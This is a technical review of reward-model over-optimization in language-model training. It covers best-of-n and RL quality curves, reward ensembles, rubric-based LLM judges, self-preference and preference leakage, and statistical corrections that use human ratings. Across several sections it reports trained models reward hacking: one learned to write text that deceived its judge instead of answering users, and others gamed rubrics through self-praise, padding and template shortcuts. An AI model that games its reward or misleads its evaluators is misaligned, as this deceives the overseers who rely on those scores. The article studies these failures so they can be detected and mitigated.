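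Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, used human ratings, including MQM ratings from WMT. They gave increasing weight to outputs that a scorer rated highly and calculated how the average human rating changed. For small amounts of optimization, they derived a gain of *Ad* + *Bd*², which is the best-of-*n* curve with *B* in place of −β. *A* depends on the correlation between score and quality, and *B* depends on quality among the outputs with extreme scores, so two scorers with the same correlation can have different curves.

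Choi and colleagues estimated both coefficients from 30% of the rated outputs and predicted the gain on the rest. On the WMT data, the average gain was 0.85 points and the average prediction error was 0.08, compared with 0.13 when they left out *B*. These results from human ratings support the first part of the curve, but they can't confirm the peak because the tests stop at a KL divergence of 0.10, and even best-of-2 selection reaches 0.19.

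*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) followed full training runs with language-model judges. A 32-billion-parameter judge, fitted to Reddit votes on human-written stories, stood in for quality. Smaller judges learned from its labels and then trained models to write stories. With one judge that reasoned before giving its verdict, the story-writing model's Elo rating (based on pairwise wins, as in chess) reached 803 and then fell to 501 by the end of training.

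Larger judges generally trained better writers, which agrees with the 2022 result. But judges that were more accurate on fixed data did not always train better writers. A version of the reasoning judge with 79.2% accuracy trained a better writer than a later version with 82.3%. Judges that answered without reasoning were less accurate than reasoning judges of the same size, yet their writers reached a higher peak in seven of eight comparisons.

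The size of the trained model may also matter more than it seemed to in 2022, when Gao and colleagues found that two models of different sizes peaked at almost the same KL divergence. In the newer experiment, with a reasoning judge, the 8-billion-parameter writer peaked at about step 130 and the 4-billion-parameter one at about step 320. Steps and KL divergence measure different things, so both results can be right, but a training length that suits a small model may be too long for a large one. Training can also stop too early. With a judge that didn't reason, weakening the pull toward the starting model raised the writer's peak rating from 357 to 1,122.

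### Models that stand in for people

Most of these experiments measure quality with a second model's score instead of human judgment. If that model shares errors with the training scorer, its score keeps rising when people would already see a decline, so the measured peak comes later than the real one. Fitting the training scorer to the second model's labels also leaves out the errors that human labelers make. Gao and colleagues point out that their set-up doesn't capture the over-optimization that can arise when labelers choose answers that only appear to be what they want.

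The story-writing experiment shows how much results can depend on the stand-in. The stand-in was a Qwen3 model that answered without reasoning, like the judges that came out ahead, so it may have shared their preferences. When Raychev and colleagues had a larger Qwen3 model compare 80 pairs of stories, it preferred the stories by writers trained with the non-reasoning judges in only 42. In one highly rated set, 94% of the stories had the same opening line. Someone who read several would notice, but a judge that compares two stories at a time cannot detect repetition across the set.

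Stiennon and colleagues' human ratings are therefore important evidence that the decline is real and not just a disagreement between two models. The synthetic experiments are useful for studying what moves the peak, but human raters may see a decline at a distance that appeared safe when a model stood in for them.

### The same reported gain on either side of the peak

Someone who sees only the training scorer sees none of this decline. In the 2022 experiments its score kept rising past the peak, eventually in rough proportion to *d*. Suppose, to keep the numbers simple, that the score gain is equal to *d*, and that three developers each select the best of 1,000 candidates with different scorers. All three report a gain of 2.43. If α is 0.8 in each case, the quality gains are:

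| β | Quality peaks at *d* = | Quality gain at *d* = 2.43 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.00 | 1.35 |
| 0.2 | 2.00 | 0.76 |
| 0.3 | 1.33 | 0.17 |

The developer with the best scorer could still improve quality by selecting more strictly. The other two have already selected too strictly, and the third has lost most of the improvement available at the peak. With 60,000 candidates, all three would report 3.16, but the third developer's quality gain would be −0.47, meaning its outputs would be worse than unselected ones.

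Reporting the KL divergence would help only if readers also knew α and β, and estimating those requires quality ratings. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) makes the related point that over-optimization is hard to detect during training without labels for the kinds of output the model is currently exploring.

### Ensembles of reward models

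Training against several reward models at once, as with the ensembles of translation metrics, can postpone the peak. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tests three ways of combining five scores: their mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a penalty proportional to their variance.

Suppose five reward models give a bad answer 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 3.0, and a good answer 0.5, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.7. The bad answer has the higher mean, 0.76 to 0.60, because one model wrongly scored it 3.0. The good answer ranks first if we use the lowest score instead (0.5 to 0.1), or if we apply a variance penalty by subtracting half the variance from the mean (0.60 to 0.13).

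The experiments gave similar results. Coste and colleagues flipped a quarter of the training labels to imitate disagreement between people, then selected among up to 12,500 answers. Quality, as measured by a larger reward model, eventually fell when they selected by the mean score, but not when they used the two cautious methods. In reinforcement learning, the cautious methods reduced over-optimization, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times larger, which noticeably lowered the final quality.

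If all five models overrate the same answer, none of these methods helps. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested how often reward models share errors. They pretrained five copies of a language model, differing only in random seed, then trained five reward models from each copy on human preferences. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when one reward model selected outputs, reward models from other copies scored its choices much lower than reward models from its own copy did. Reinforcement learning increased the disagreement further.

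Reward model ensembles drawn from different copies worked better than ensembles from one copy, and both worked better than a single reward model. With either kind of ensemble, the model being trained still exploited errors that all the members shared. Summarizers trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for general quality wrote summaries that were too long, and chat assistants overused stock answer formats. Coste and colleagues' results may look better because they used a reward model to measure success.

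The experiment also implies that a held-out scorer overestimates the gain if it is built on the same pretrained model as the training scorer, even if its developers fitted it separately. Eisenstein and colleagues suspect that an earlier evaluation of a chat assistant understated the problem for this reason. The assistant's developers split their preference data between a training scorer and a measuring scorer but built both on models with the same pretraining data.

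### Refreshing the reward model

Another remedy is to collect human labels on the model's latest outputs, update the reward model and continue training. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) explains that this is needed because the reward model learned from the starting model's outputs. Few of those deserved high scores, so the reward model is least reliable at the high scores that training produces. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that if a reward model can't represent human preferences exactly, even unlimited labels on the starting model's outputs may not lead to the best result.

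Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If training covers a total distance *d* in *k* equal rounds, with a fresh reward model each time, the gain is

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta\log\frac{d}{k}\right) = d(\alpha - \beta\log d) + \beta d\log k$$

In the reinforcement-learning example, splitting a run with a KL divergence of 60 into two rounds would raise the gain from 0.70 to 1.78, because each round stops before its peak. This estimate assumes that α and β stay the same and that the distances add up, which can't hold for an unlimited number of rounds.

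Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi's *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that over-optimization tended to shrink from round to round, but many set-ups failed to recover from over-optimization in an early round. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested refreshing the scorer on current models. They trained Qwen3-8B to write stories, with Claude Opus 4.1 in place of a human expert. Training against an unrefined Qwen grader produced 8% of the improvement from training directly on the expert's scores. Repeatedly fine-tuning the grader on the expert's written assessments of new stories produced the full improvement with a third as many expert assessments.

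A grader trained on the expert's scores without the written reasons did much worse. Each refresh of the grader sharply raised its correlation with the expert on the latest stories, but training over-optimized against it again within 200 steps, and the correlation fell.

A refreshed scorer is still unfit to certify the final model because the agreement measured at the last refresh describes outputs from before the last round of training, and that round selected for whatever errors the refresh had left. Another refresh after training would help, but the new version may keep old errors that the model has already learned to exploit. When Ye and Benton refreshed the grader by rewriting its instructions, its agreement with the expert generally did not return to its original level. The human labels collected for a final refresh are better evidence than the scorer fitted to them, as long as the labelers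 rated a random sample of the final model's outputs.

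## Language-model judges used for both reward and evaluation

When the scorer is a prompted language model, as with GEMBA, developers can use the same instructions to produce a reward during training and a benchmark score afterwards, so using it for both takes almost no extra work. Some forms of this overlap are hard to spot. The training judge and the final judge may be the same model or two models from the same family, or the final judge may have written the data from which the trained model, or its training judge, learned.

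### From chat benchmarks to rewards

Most chat questions have no single right answer, so benchmarks such as MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, both from 2023, use a strong language model as the judge. On Arena-Hard, a later benchmark, the judge compares each answer with one from a baseline model, and the score is how often the tested model wins.

Developers also use such judgments for training. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) traces rewards based on written criteria to Constitutional AI, a 2022 method that applied one fixed list of principles to every task. More recent work uses a separate rubric for each prompt. Physicians wrote the rubrics for HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations.

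Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, give a common formula for the reward. For a question *x* and an answer *o*,

$$r(x, o) = \frac{\sum_k w_k z_k}{\sum_k \max(w_k, 0)}$$

Here *w*ₖ is the weight of criterion *k*, and *z*ₖ is 1 if the judge finds that the answer meets it and 0 otherwise. Suppose a rubric on chest pain gives 5 points for telling the reader to call an ambulance, 3 for listing other warning signs and 2 for clear language, and takes off 4 for a false claim. A clear answer that tells the reader to call an ambulance but lists no other warning signs gets 7/10 = 0.7. If it also contains a false claim, it should get 0.3, but a judge that misses the claim still gives it 0.7.

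### One judge in both roles

Selection alone is enough to inflate a judge's score, as Pombal and colleagues found with Prometheus 2 and InstructScore. These are the scores from their Chinese-to-English test (higher is better in every column):

| | Prometheus 2 | InstructScore | COMET | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 3.54 | −6.07 | 81.58 | 49.80 |
| Selection by Prometheus 2 | 4.06 | −5.99 | 80.78 | 46.99 |
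| Selection by InstructScore | 3.66 | −4.86 | 81.00 | 47.24 |
| Selection by COMET | 3.58 | −5.83 | 82.32 | 48.87 |

InstructScore rose by 1.21 points on the outputs it selected itself but by only 0.08 on those Prometheus 2 selected, and it scored COMET's selections higher than Prometheus 2's. The fall in COMET is a worse sign than the fall in chrF because COMET usually rises when another learned metric makes the selection.

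Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, tracked the same problem during training. They trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both graded the model's answers to 1,000 difficult HealthBench prompts. Both scores rose at first, but the score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising to 72%. In a similar run on science questions, the score from Claude fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600.

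A constant difference in strictness would not explain why Claude's scores fell while GPT-4o-mini's rose, because it would lower Claude's whole curve. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that Claude's errors might change as the answers change, so they also examined the answers and the criteria that GPT-4o-mini credited too freely. Both suggested that the model had learned template-like shortcuts. As a partial remedy, they leave a random 30% to 50% of the criteria out of the reward at each step, so that no single criterion always counts. With half left out, Claude's score on the science questions still fell from its peak, but by 16.4 points instead of 21.5.

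Mahmoud and colleagues show how much the quality of the training judge matters. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with either GPT-4o-mini or GPT-OSS-120B, a large open model from OpenAI, as the judge. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the results. On answers from the untrained model, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones, and GPT-OSS-120B on 92% of both. During training, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly begun to credit, and counted the share that all three panel members rejected:

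| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The judge was right about four in five criteria on ordinary answers, but it was wrong about most of the criteria it newly credited late in training. With GPT-OSS-120B, the training score and the panel's score stayed close.

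The two training judges made the same kinds of mistake, although GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many. They gave credit for a criterion with several parts when the answer met only one, credited points the answer didn't state, or accepted a passage that was only roughly on topic. Since judges of such different strength make these mistakes, the panel probably makes some of them too. The method can't count an error that even one panel member also makes. However, the panel members agreed with medical and scientific experts about as well as experts agree with each other.

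Changing the judge's instructions can also expose a flaw. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a rubric judge gave high scores to answers that merely claimed to be correct. Regrading the answers with instructions not to reward such claims lowered the average score, which had been 0.83. This method works only for flaws that someone has already noticed.

### Self-preference and model families

A judge may also overrate text from its own model, even if no model was trained against that judge. In 2024, Panickssery and others reported that language models could recognize their own news summaries and tended to favor them. According to *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025), this preference rose roughly linearly with a model's ability to recognize its own text. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) adds that fine-tuning strengthened both the recognition and the preference.

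A strong model is often right to prefer its own answer. Later studies therefore used an outside standard, such as human preferences, checkable answers or labels from models not involved in the comparison. They counted only the votes a judge gave its own answer when that answer was the worse of the two by that standard.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, point out a remaining problem. A model that got a question wrong may also be bad at judging answers to it, and so may vote for its own wrong answer by guesswork. As a control, they replaced the judge's bad answer with another model's bad answer to the same question. If a judge votes for its own bad answers 50% of the time and for other models' bad answers 45% of the time, only the difference of 5 points is self-preference. Here are some of their results:

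| Judge | Task | Votes for its own worse answer | Difference from control (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | News summaries (XSUM) | 47.2% | −22.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | News summaries (XSUM) | 50.0% | −19.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | German–English translation | 42.4% | 3.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | German–English translation | 23.3% | 8.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Multiple choice (MMLU) | 62.0% | 19.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Multiple choice (MMLU) | 65.4% | 23.3 |

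The control accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference measured over 37,448 comparisons. In the repeat of Panickssery's experiment, the GPT models voted for their own worse summaries less often than for other models' worse summaries. However, GPT-5 decided which summaries were worse, and it comes from the same company as both judges. The remaining bias is small for most of the translation results but large for some of the bigger models on MMLU, where the correct answers are known, so no model had to supply the labels.

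A judge can also favor other models from its own family. The main judge in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which also graded other Anthropic models. A check with five judges put the bias toward a judge's own family at no more than 1.5 points on a 0-to-10 scale. The paper calls this mild, but 1.5 points is enough to decide a comparison between two similar models. When three judges from other companies ranked the Anthropic models, their rankings had an average correlation of only 0.60 with Claude's.

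A judge's constant preference for a model affects a reported gain less than these figures suggest. If the judge overrates the model by 1.5 points both before and after training, the error cancels out of the difference, though it still affects comparisons with other models. The judge's preferences can inflate the gain if training moves the model's writing closer to what the judge favors, and rewards from that judge or a related model would tend to do this.

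### A final judge that taught the training judge

In 2025, Dawei Li and others coined the term "preference leakage" for a less visible overlap, in which the judge is related to the model that wrote the training data. A model trained on another model's answers picks up some of their style, and a judge that shares that style may then overrate the trained model's answers. *RIVAL* had this kind of overlap because GPT-4o both wrote the translations that the reward model learned to favor and later graded the results.

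Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested a related arrangement, in which the judges used for training had been trained on the final judge's scores. GPT-OSS-120B scored a large set of answers from 0 to 9, and smaller Qwen3 models were trained to reproduce those scores. The Qwen3 models then served as judges in training several chat models, and GPT-OSS-120B graded the resulting chat models.

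Some of the small judges gave a score directly. Models trained with them reached almost the highest possible training score, but the scores GPT-OSS-120B gave these models eventually fell, as in other over-optimization experiments. Other small judges had also learned from GPT-OSS-120B's written reasoning. Both scores rose for models trained with these judges, but when the researchers read 100 answers from a trained Llama model, they found that it had learned to write text that misled the judge instead of doing what the user asked.

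The same Llama model also did well on Arena-Hard with GPT-4.1 as the judge. In creative writing, it beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time and ranked above Gemini 2.5. Arena-Hard uses different prompts and compares answers in pairs, so the deception didn't depend on one set of instructions. But GPT-4.1 and GPT-OSS-120B both come from OpenAI, so the result doesn't show whether the deception would work on another company's judge.

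One comparison suggests that the small judges had inherited weaknesses from their teacher. When Liu and colleagues trained 4-billion-parameter judges without the written reasoning, the judges' agreement with GPT-OSS-120B was 85.1 out of 100, compared with 85.9 for those trained with it. Yet models trained on the judges without reasoning no longer scored well with GPT-OSS-120B. Agreement on ordinary answers was therefore a very poor guide to whether text that fooled the small judge would also fool the large one.

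A chat benchmark can miss damage even when its judge had no part in training. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases in a rubric judge by adding a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer had a chosen feature. In one run the feature was praise for the answer itself:

| Qwen3-4B | Instruction following | Arena-Hard |
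|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.7 | 10.3 |
| Trained without the bonus | 33.3 | 8.5 |
| Trained with the bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 10.5 |

Arena-Hard ranked the damaged model first. Wang and colleagues suspect that Arena-Hard's judge also favors text of this kind. However, the differences are only about two points, and Arena-Hard scores did fall in a medical version of the experiment. The planted bonus is also very large, and an answer needed a score of just over 0.5 to count as successful, so natural biases would probably take longer to do as much harm.

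Models began exploiting a bias by around step 100 when good and bad answers had the favored feature about equally often, but only after step 450 when good answers had it much less often than bad ones. A bias toward something that looks like part of a good answer is therefore likely to do damage early, and reviewers are also least likely to question that kind of bias.

### Accurate judges and incomplete rubrics

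A second judge gives limited protection if it uses the same rubric. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with the accurate training judge, all three panel members compared the trained model with the original. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they were given the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they were not.

On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to whether an answer contained something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% went to whether claims were true or unwanted content was absent, so adding material was the easiest way to score higher. Judges without a rubric may undervalue thoroughness, which could explain part of the reversal, but it doesn't easily explain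 the drop in factual correctness.

### Questions with known answers

The overlap does much less harm when the judge has the correct answer. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models*, trained a Qwen3 reasoning model to answer factual questions more directly. GPT-4o compared each answer with the correct one and gave a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The same version of GPT-4o, with the same prompt, then graded the model on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. Accuracy rose from 18.9% to 28.3%.

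The overlap between reward and evaluation is nearly complete, but the gain is still fairly convincing. GPT-4o only had to decide whether two short answers meant the same thing, and the tested model couldn't see the correct one. If accuracy had really stayed at 18.9%, GPT-4o would have to have accepted about 12% of the wrong answers, and a third of the answers it marked correct would be wrong. Someone with the answer key could rule that out by checking fifty of the answers marked correct.

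Mao and colleagues also used a second benchmark, AA-Omniscience, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the grader, and accuracy rose only from 16.1% to 18.6%. The smaller gain is weak evidence that GPT-4o graded too leniently, because the two benchmarks already ranked models differently before training. A sister model that answers without long reasoning scored higher than the reasoning model on SimpleQA but lower on AA-Omniscience.

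An answer key doesn't make every judge reliable. Mao and colleagues warn that a weaker judge may accept long but incorrect answers, and that training would then reward them. The key also covers only the fact in question, so false statements elsewhere in a response can go unpenalized.

Zhang and colleagues used different models for reward and evaluation but had no answer key. They trained small Qwen models with either Qwen2.5-3B or GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, and graded them with GPT-OSS-120B, which they describe as an external grader. It is external in that it gave no rewards, and it comes from a different company than the Qwen judge, but it is a larger model from the same family as GPT-OSS-20B.

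The relationship between the two GPT-OSS models makes one finding harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues compared judges that answered true or false for each criterion with judges that gave a rating from 0 to 10. Training with ratings produced the better model in seven of eight comparisons with GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, but in only three of eight with the Qwen judge. Ratings produce fewer ties, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that a more capable judge may make better use of the finer scale. But the same pattern would appear if the two GPT-OSS models shared rating habits that training passed on. A final judge from a third company could help distinguish these explanations.

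### When a second judge adds little

The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) calls it "a circular test" to train a model with a judge and then evaluate it with the same judge family. It recommends evaluating with an unrelated judge, human ratings held back from training, or a substitute task with checkable answers. Another survey, *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), suggests a more capable judge or a different rubric, backed up by checkable cases and human review. A more capable judge from the same family looks like the weakest of these options, given how GPT-OSS-120B graded models trained with judges that had learned from it.

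Reusing the training judge for evaluation can still be reasonable. In the normal model, the score gain exceeds the real gain by a fraction var(*e*)/var(*Q*) of the real gain. If the judge's error variance is 5% of the variance in quality, grading with that judge overstates the gain by 5%. A less accurate second judge would remove this small bias but add noise, which could easily matter more on a small test set. The GPT-OSS-120B run partly supports this argument, since its scores followed the panel's throughout training.

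Two strong judges may also agree so closely that the second rarely changes a conclusion. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol graded 306 runs by AI agents on scientific tasks, and their scores had a rank correlation of 0.91. Such a correlation can hide poor choices between answers to the same question, as Landesberg's tests showed, and the judges may agree partly because they make the same errors. The correlation was also measured on runs that nobody had optimized for either judge. In the medical experiment, GPT-4o-mini's and Claude's scores moved together for only the first 240 steps.

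## Ways to obtain evidence that does not depend on the training scorer

A second scorer is a useful check on the first only if it makes different errors. Developers usually infer this from the scorers' names or makers, but they can also measure whether the errors differ.

### Choosing a held-out scorer

The correlation between two scorers is easy to compute but can be misleading as a measure of their independence. On English–Chinese translations, Pombal and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.67 between COMET and chrF, a formula that involves no training, but only 0.56 between COMET and its close relative CometKiwi. CometKiwi correlated more strongly with the reference-free version of MetricX (0.62), which comes from a rival developer, than with COMET. Whether two scorers use a reference translation seems to affect their correlation about as much as who built them. A developer who trained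 on COMET and then chose the scorer least correlated with it would pick the reference-free version of XCOMET (0.41), which comes from the same makers as COMET.

A small selection experiment gives a better answer. The training scorer picks the best of several candidates for each source text. Human raters and the proposed held-out scorer then both grade the picks against randomly chosen candidates. If all the scores are on the same scale, the normal model gives

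$$\Delta M' - \Delta Q = \frac{\text{cov}(e, e')}{\text{var}(M)}\,\Delta M$$

so the amount by which the held-out scorer's gain exceeds the human gain measures the shared error. In the earlier example with 16 candidates, the training scorer rose by 3.53. If the held-out scorer rose by 2.21 and the human ratings by 0.88, the covariance of the errors would be about 1.5. With 400 source texts and accurate raters, the human gain would have a standard error of about 0.07, which is easily small enough to detect a difference of this size.

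The ratings cost money, but other teams can reuse the result because it describes a pair of scorers. The result may not hold under much stronger optimization, which can expose errors that mild selection does not.

Formula-based metrics are attractive held-out scorers because nobody fitted them to human ratings, but they fail to detect many real improvements. In *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018) had crowdworkers check 1,455 answers from question-answering systems. Of the answers with a ROUGE-L score above 0.5, 94% were correct, but so were 71% of those below 0.5. One low-scoring answer defined onomatopoeia correctly, but in different words from the reference. A model could therefore learn to answer many more questions correctly without much change in its ROUGE score.

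A formula also stops being independent evidence once someone optimizes for it. Chaganty and colleagues cite a 2008 analysis of a summarization contest in which developers had tuned their systems until the ROUGE scores were indistinguishable from those of human writers, although human ratings had hardly improved.

### Agreement and disagreement among several scorers

Papers often report four or five metrics and point out that most of them improved. This count is misleading if the scorers share errors. Suppose that three learned scorers each have an error covariance of 1.5 with the training scorer, as above, and that a formula-based metric has none. The learned scorers each show a gain of 2.21, while the formula-based metric shows the true gain of 0.88. The average of all four is 1.88, and adding more learned scorers of the same kind would move it further from the truth. If the candidates didn't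 differ in quality but the scorers' errors stayed the same, the three learned scorers would still each show a gain of 1.53, so three of the four metrics would show an improvement that didn't exist.

Agreement among scorers is stronger evidence when they work in different ways. Four learned metrics are more likely to share errors than a combination of a word-overlap metric, a learned scorer, a language-model judge from another company, and a simple program that checks length or language.

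Disagreement between metrics is harder to interpret, because chrF fell both when Freitag and colleagues obtained a real improvement with BLEURT and when MetricX was used to select translations that human raters did not find better.

A developer who reads the 50 outputs on which the scorers disagree most will often find the cause of the disagreement, such as padding or the wrong language. Those outputs are not a random sample, so they can't show how common that cause is.

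### Adjusting the training scorer's values

Pombal and colleagues' MintAdjust tries to remove the inflation without any human ratings. They tested it on the 2024 WMT contest, where a Tower system had used COMET to select its translations. The method has three steps:

1. Take translations that COMET did not help select. Pombal and colleagues used Tower's ordinary greedy translations. Score each one with COMET and also with chrF, CometKiwi, XCOMET and MetricX.
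2. Fit a model that predicts the COMET score of a translation from its four other scores. They used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many small decision trees, in this case 1,000.
3. Score every contest translation with the four other scorers, and use the predicted COMET score in place of the real one.

Suppose ordinary translations with a certain combination of the four other scores average 0.84 on COMET. If a translation selected by COMET has the same four scores but a COMET score of 0.88, MintAdjust gives it 0.84.

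The method treats whatever the other scorers can't predict as error, so it removes any real improvement that only COMET detects. It also leaves part of the inflation in place when the other scorers share COMET's error, because their scores rise too. Pombal and colleagues acknowledge this second problem and hope that a varied set of scorers will reduce it.

They measured how well each method ranked the Tower entry against other systems, using soft pairwise accuracy averaged over 11 language pairs. The second column covers only comparisons with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro:

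| | All systems | Strong systems |
|---|---|---|
| chrF | 0.5958 | 0.4556 |
| MetricX | 0.8219 | 0.6522 |
| COMET, unadjusted | 0.8277 | 0.6775 |
| Average of several scorers | 0.8190 | 0.6757 |
| MintAdjust | 0.8278 | 0.6846 |

The adjustment improved accuracy by 0.0001 over all systems. Among strong systems it improved accuracy by 0.0071, and in six of the 11 language pairs the adjusted and unadjusted accuracies were identical. For English to Japanese, accuracy among strong systems rose from 0.301 to 0.316, so both versions scored the wrong system higher most of the time.

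Much of the poor average comes from one language pair, English to Ukrainian, where adjustment lowered the accuracy over all systems from 0.814 to 0.715. Without that pair, MintAdjust would be ahead by about 0.01, but a developer wouldn't know in advance which pairs to leave out.

Pombal and colleagues did better with other versions, reaching an accuracy of 0.866 over all systems when they used only scorers that read the reference and fitted the regression on all the other systems' translations. But this was the best of 18 combinations on one test set, so some of its lead is probably luck. A plain average of the same scorers reached 0.846, which suggests that the choice of scorers mattered more than the regression.

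MintAdjust takes almost no compute to run, but it requires knowing which scorer influenced the system. Its test included only one entry whose outputs had been selected with one metric. It is unknown whether MintAdjust can correct the scores of a model trained by reinforcement learning.

### Correcting a scorer with a small human sample

A few hundred human ratings can remove the scorer's bias altogether. Suppose a developer wants to know how much a model improved on average. The trained and untrained models answer the same inputs. On each input, let *F* be the trained model's score minus the untrained model's score, and let *H* be the same difference in human ratings. People rate a random sample of *L* inputs, and the scorer grades those as well as *U* others. The prediction-powered estimate of the gain is

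$$\hat\delta = \bar H_L + \lambda\left(\bar F_U - \bar F_L\right)$$

The bars mark averages, and λ is a weight the developer chooses. Because people rated a random sample, the scorer's average on the rated inputs has the same expected value as its average on the others. The expected value of the bracket is zero, so the expected value of the whole estimate is the true human gain. This holds however biased the scorer is, even if it is the training scorer.

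Suppose the gain on 2,000 unrated inputs is 4.0 according to the scorer. On 200 rated inputs, the gain is 3.8 according to the scorer and 1.0 according to the raters. With λ = 1, the estimate is 1.0 + (4.0 − 3.8) = 1.2. This is the same as subtracting 2.8, the scorer's overestimate on the rated inputs, from 4.0.

The scorer contributes only the 0.2, which adjusts the estimate because the rated inputs appear slightly less favorable to the trained model than the rest.

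For a fixed λ, the variance of the estimate is

$$\text{var}(\hat\delta) = \frac{\text{var}(H)}{L} - \frac{2\lambda\,\text{cov}(H, F)}{L} + \lambda^2\left(\frac{1}{L} + \frac{1}{U}\right)\text{var}(F)$$

and it is smallest at

$$\lambda^* = \frac{\text{cov}(H, F)}{(1 + L/U)\,\text{var}(F)}, \qquad \text{var}(\hat\delta) = \frac{\text{var}(H)}{L}\left(1 - \frac{U}{L+U}\,\rho^2\right)$$

where ρ is the correlation between *H* and *F*.

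A poorly chosen weight λ can make the estimate less precise than the human ratings alone. If both differences have a standard deviation of 6 and their correlation is 0.4, the human ratings alone give a standard error of 0.42, while λ = 1 gives 0.48. The best weight is 0.36, which gives an estimate of 1.07 and a standard error of 0.39. Without the scorer, the developer would need about 234 ratings instead of 200 to match that precision.

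### How much labeling a scorer saves

Chaganty and colleagues introduced this way of combining people and metrics to the evaluation of generated text in 2018, using a statistical technique called control variates. They estimated the quality of one system at a time and proved that no other unbiased estimator that uses the same ratings and metric has a lower worst-case variance. When the metric has scored many more outputs than people have, the share of human ratings it saves is

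$$\frac{\rho^2}{1 + \gamma}$$

Here ρ is the correlation between the metric and the average judgment of many raters, and γ is the variance of individual raters' judgments divided by the variance of quality. For overall ratings of news summaries, γ was 1.00, so even a perfect metric could have saved only half the ratings. A metric can't reduce the number of ratings needed to average out raters' disagreement.

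In experiments on summaries and question answering, metrics such as ROUGE saved only 7% to 13%. It also helped to have raters correct summaries instead of scoring them and to use the amount of correction as the measure, which lowered γ to 0.36. However, each corrected summary cost about $0.40, compared with $0.15 for a score, and the amount of correction a text needs isn't quite the same as its quality.

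Learned metrics have improved the savings only a little. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, adapted the method to differences between translation systems, with the formulas given above. They then calculated how much each available metric would save on six WMT test sets, averaged over all pairs of systems:

| Test set | Best metric | Ratings saved | Saved by BLEU |
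|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, 2022 | MetricX | 15.5% | 1.3% |
| English–Russian, 2022 | MetricX | 13.5% | 1.4% |
| Chinese–English, 2022 | COMET-22 | 9.3% | 0.5% |
| English–Chinese, 2023 | CometKiwi | 18.6% | 0.3% |
| Japanese–English, 2023 | CometKiwi-XXL | 10.1% | 1.6% |
| Czech–Ukrainian, 2024 | MetricX-24 | 12.4% | 4.3% |

How well a metric ranks systems is a poor guide to how many human ratings it saves. On the English–Chinese set, Prism-src had a soft pairwise accuracy of 0.549, barely above chance, while MetricX-23 had 0.908. Yet Prism-src would save 7.4% of the ratings and MetricX-23 would save 6.1%. A scorer that consistently scores the wrong systems higher can still track differences between segments, and the human ratings correct that consistent error.

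The main benefit of correcting automatic scores with human ratings is that the confidence intervals reflect the actual uncertainty. When Gao and colleagues calculated 95% confidence intervals for the difference between two systems from GEMBA scores alone, the intervals were narrow but contained the true difference in human ratings only about 30% of the time. After correction with human ratings, they contained it close to 95% of the time and were still narrower than intervals based on the ratings alone.

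Raters should judge both systems on the same inputs, because using different inputs for each system increased the variance of human-only estimates by 16% to 181% on average, depending on the test set. The standard significance test can also be unreliable for very small samples. In simulations with 20 ratings, it found a nonexistent difference up to 12% of the time instead of the intended 5%. A permutation test stayed close to 5%.

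### Why the ratings must cover the optimized outputs

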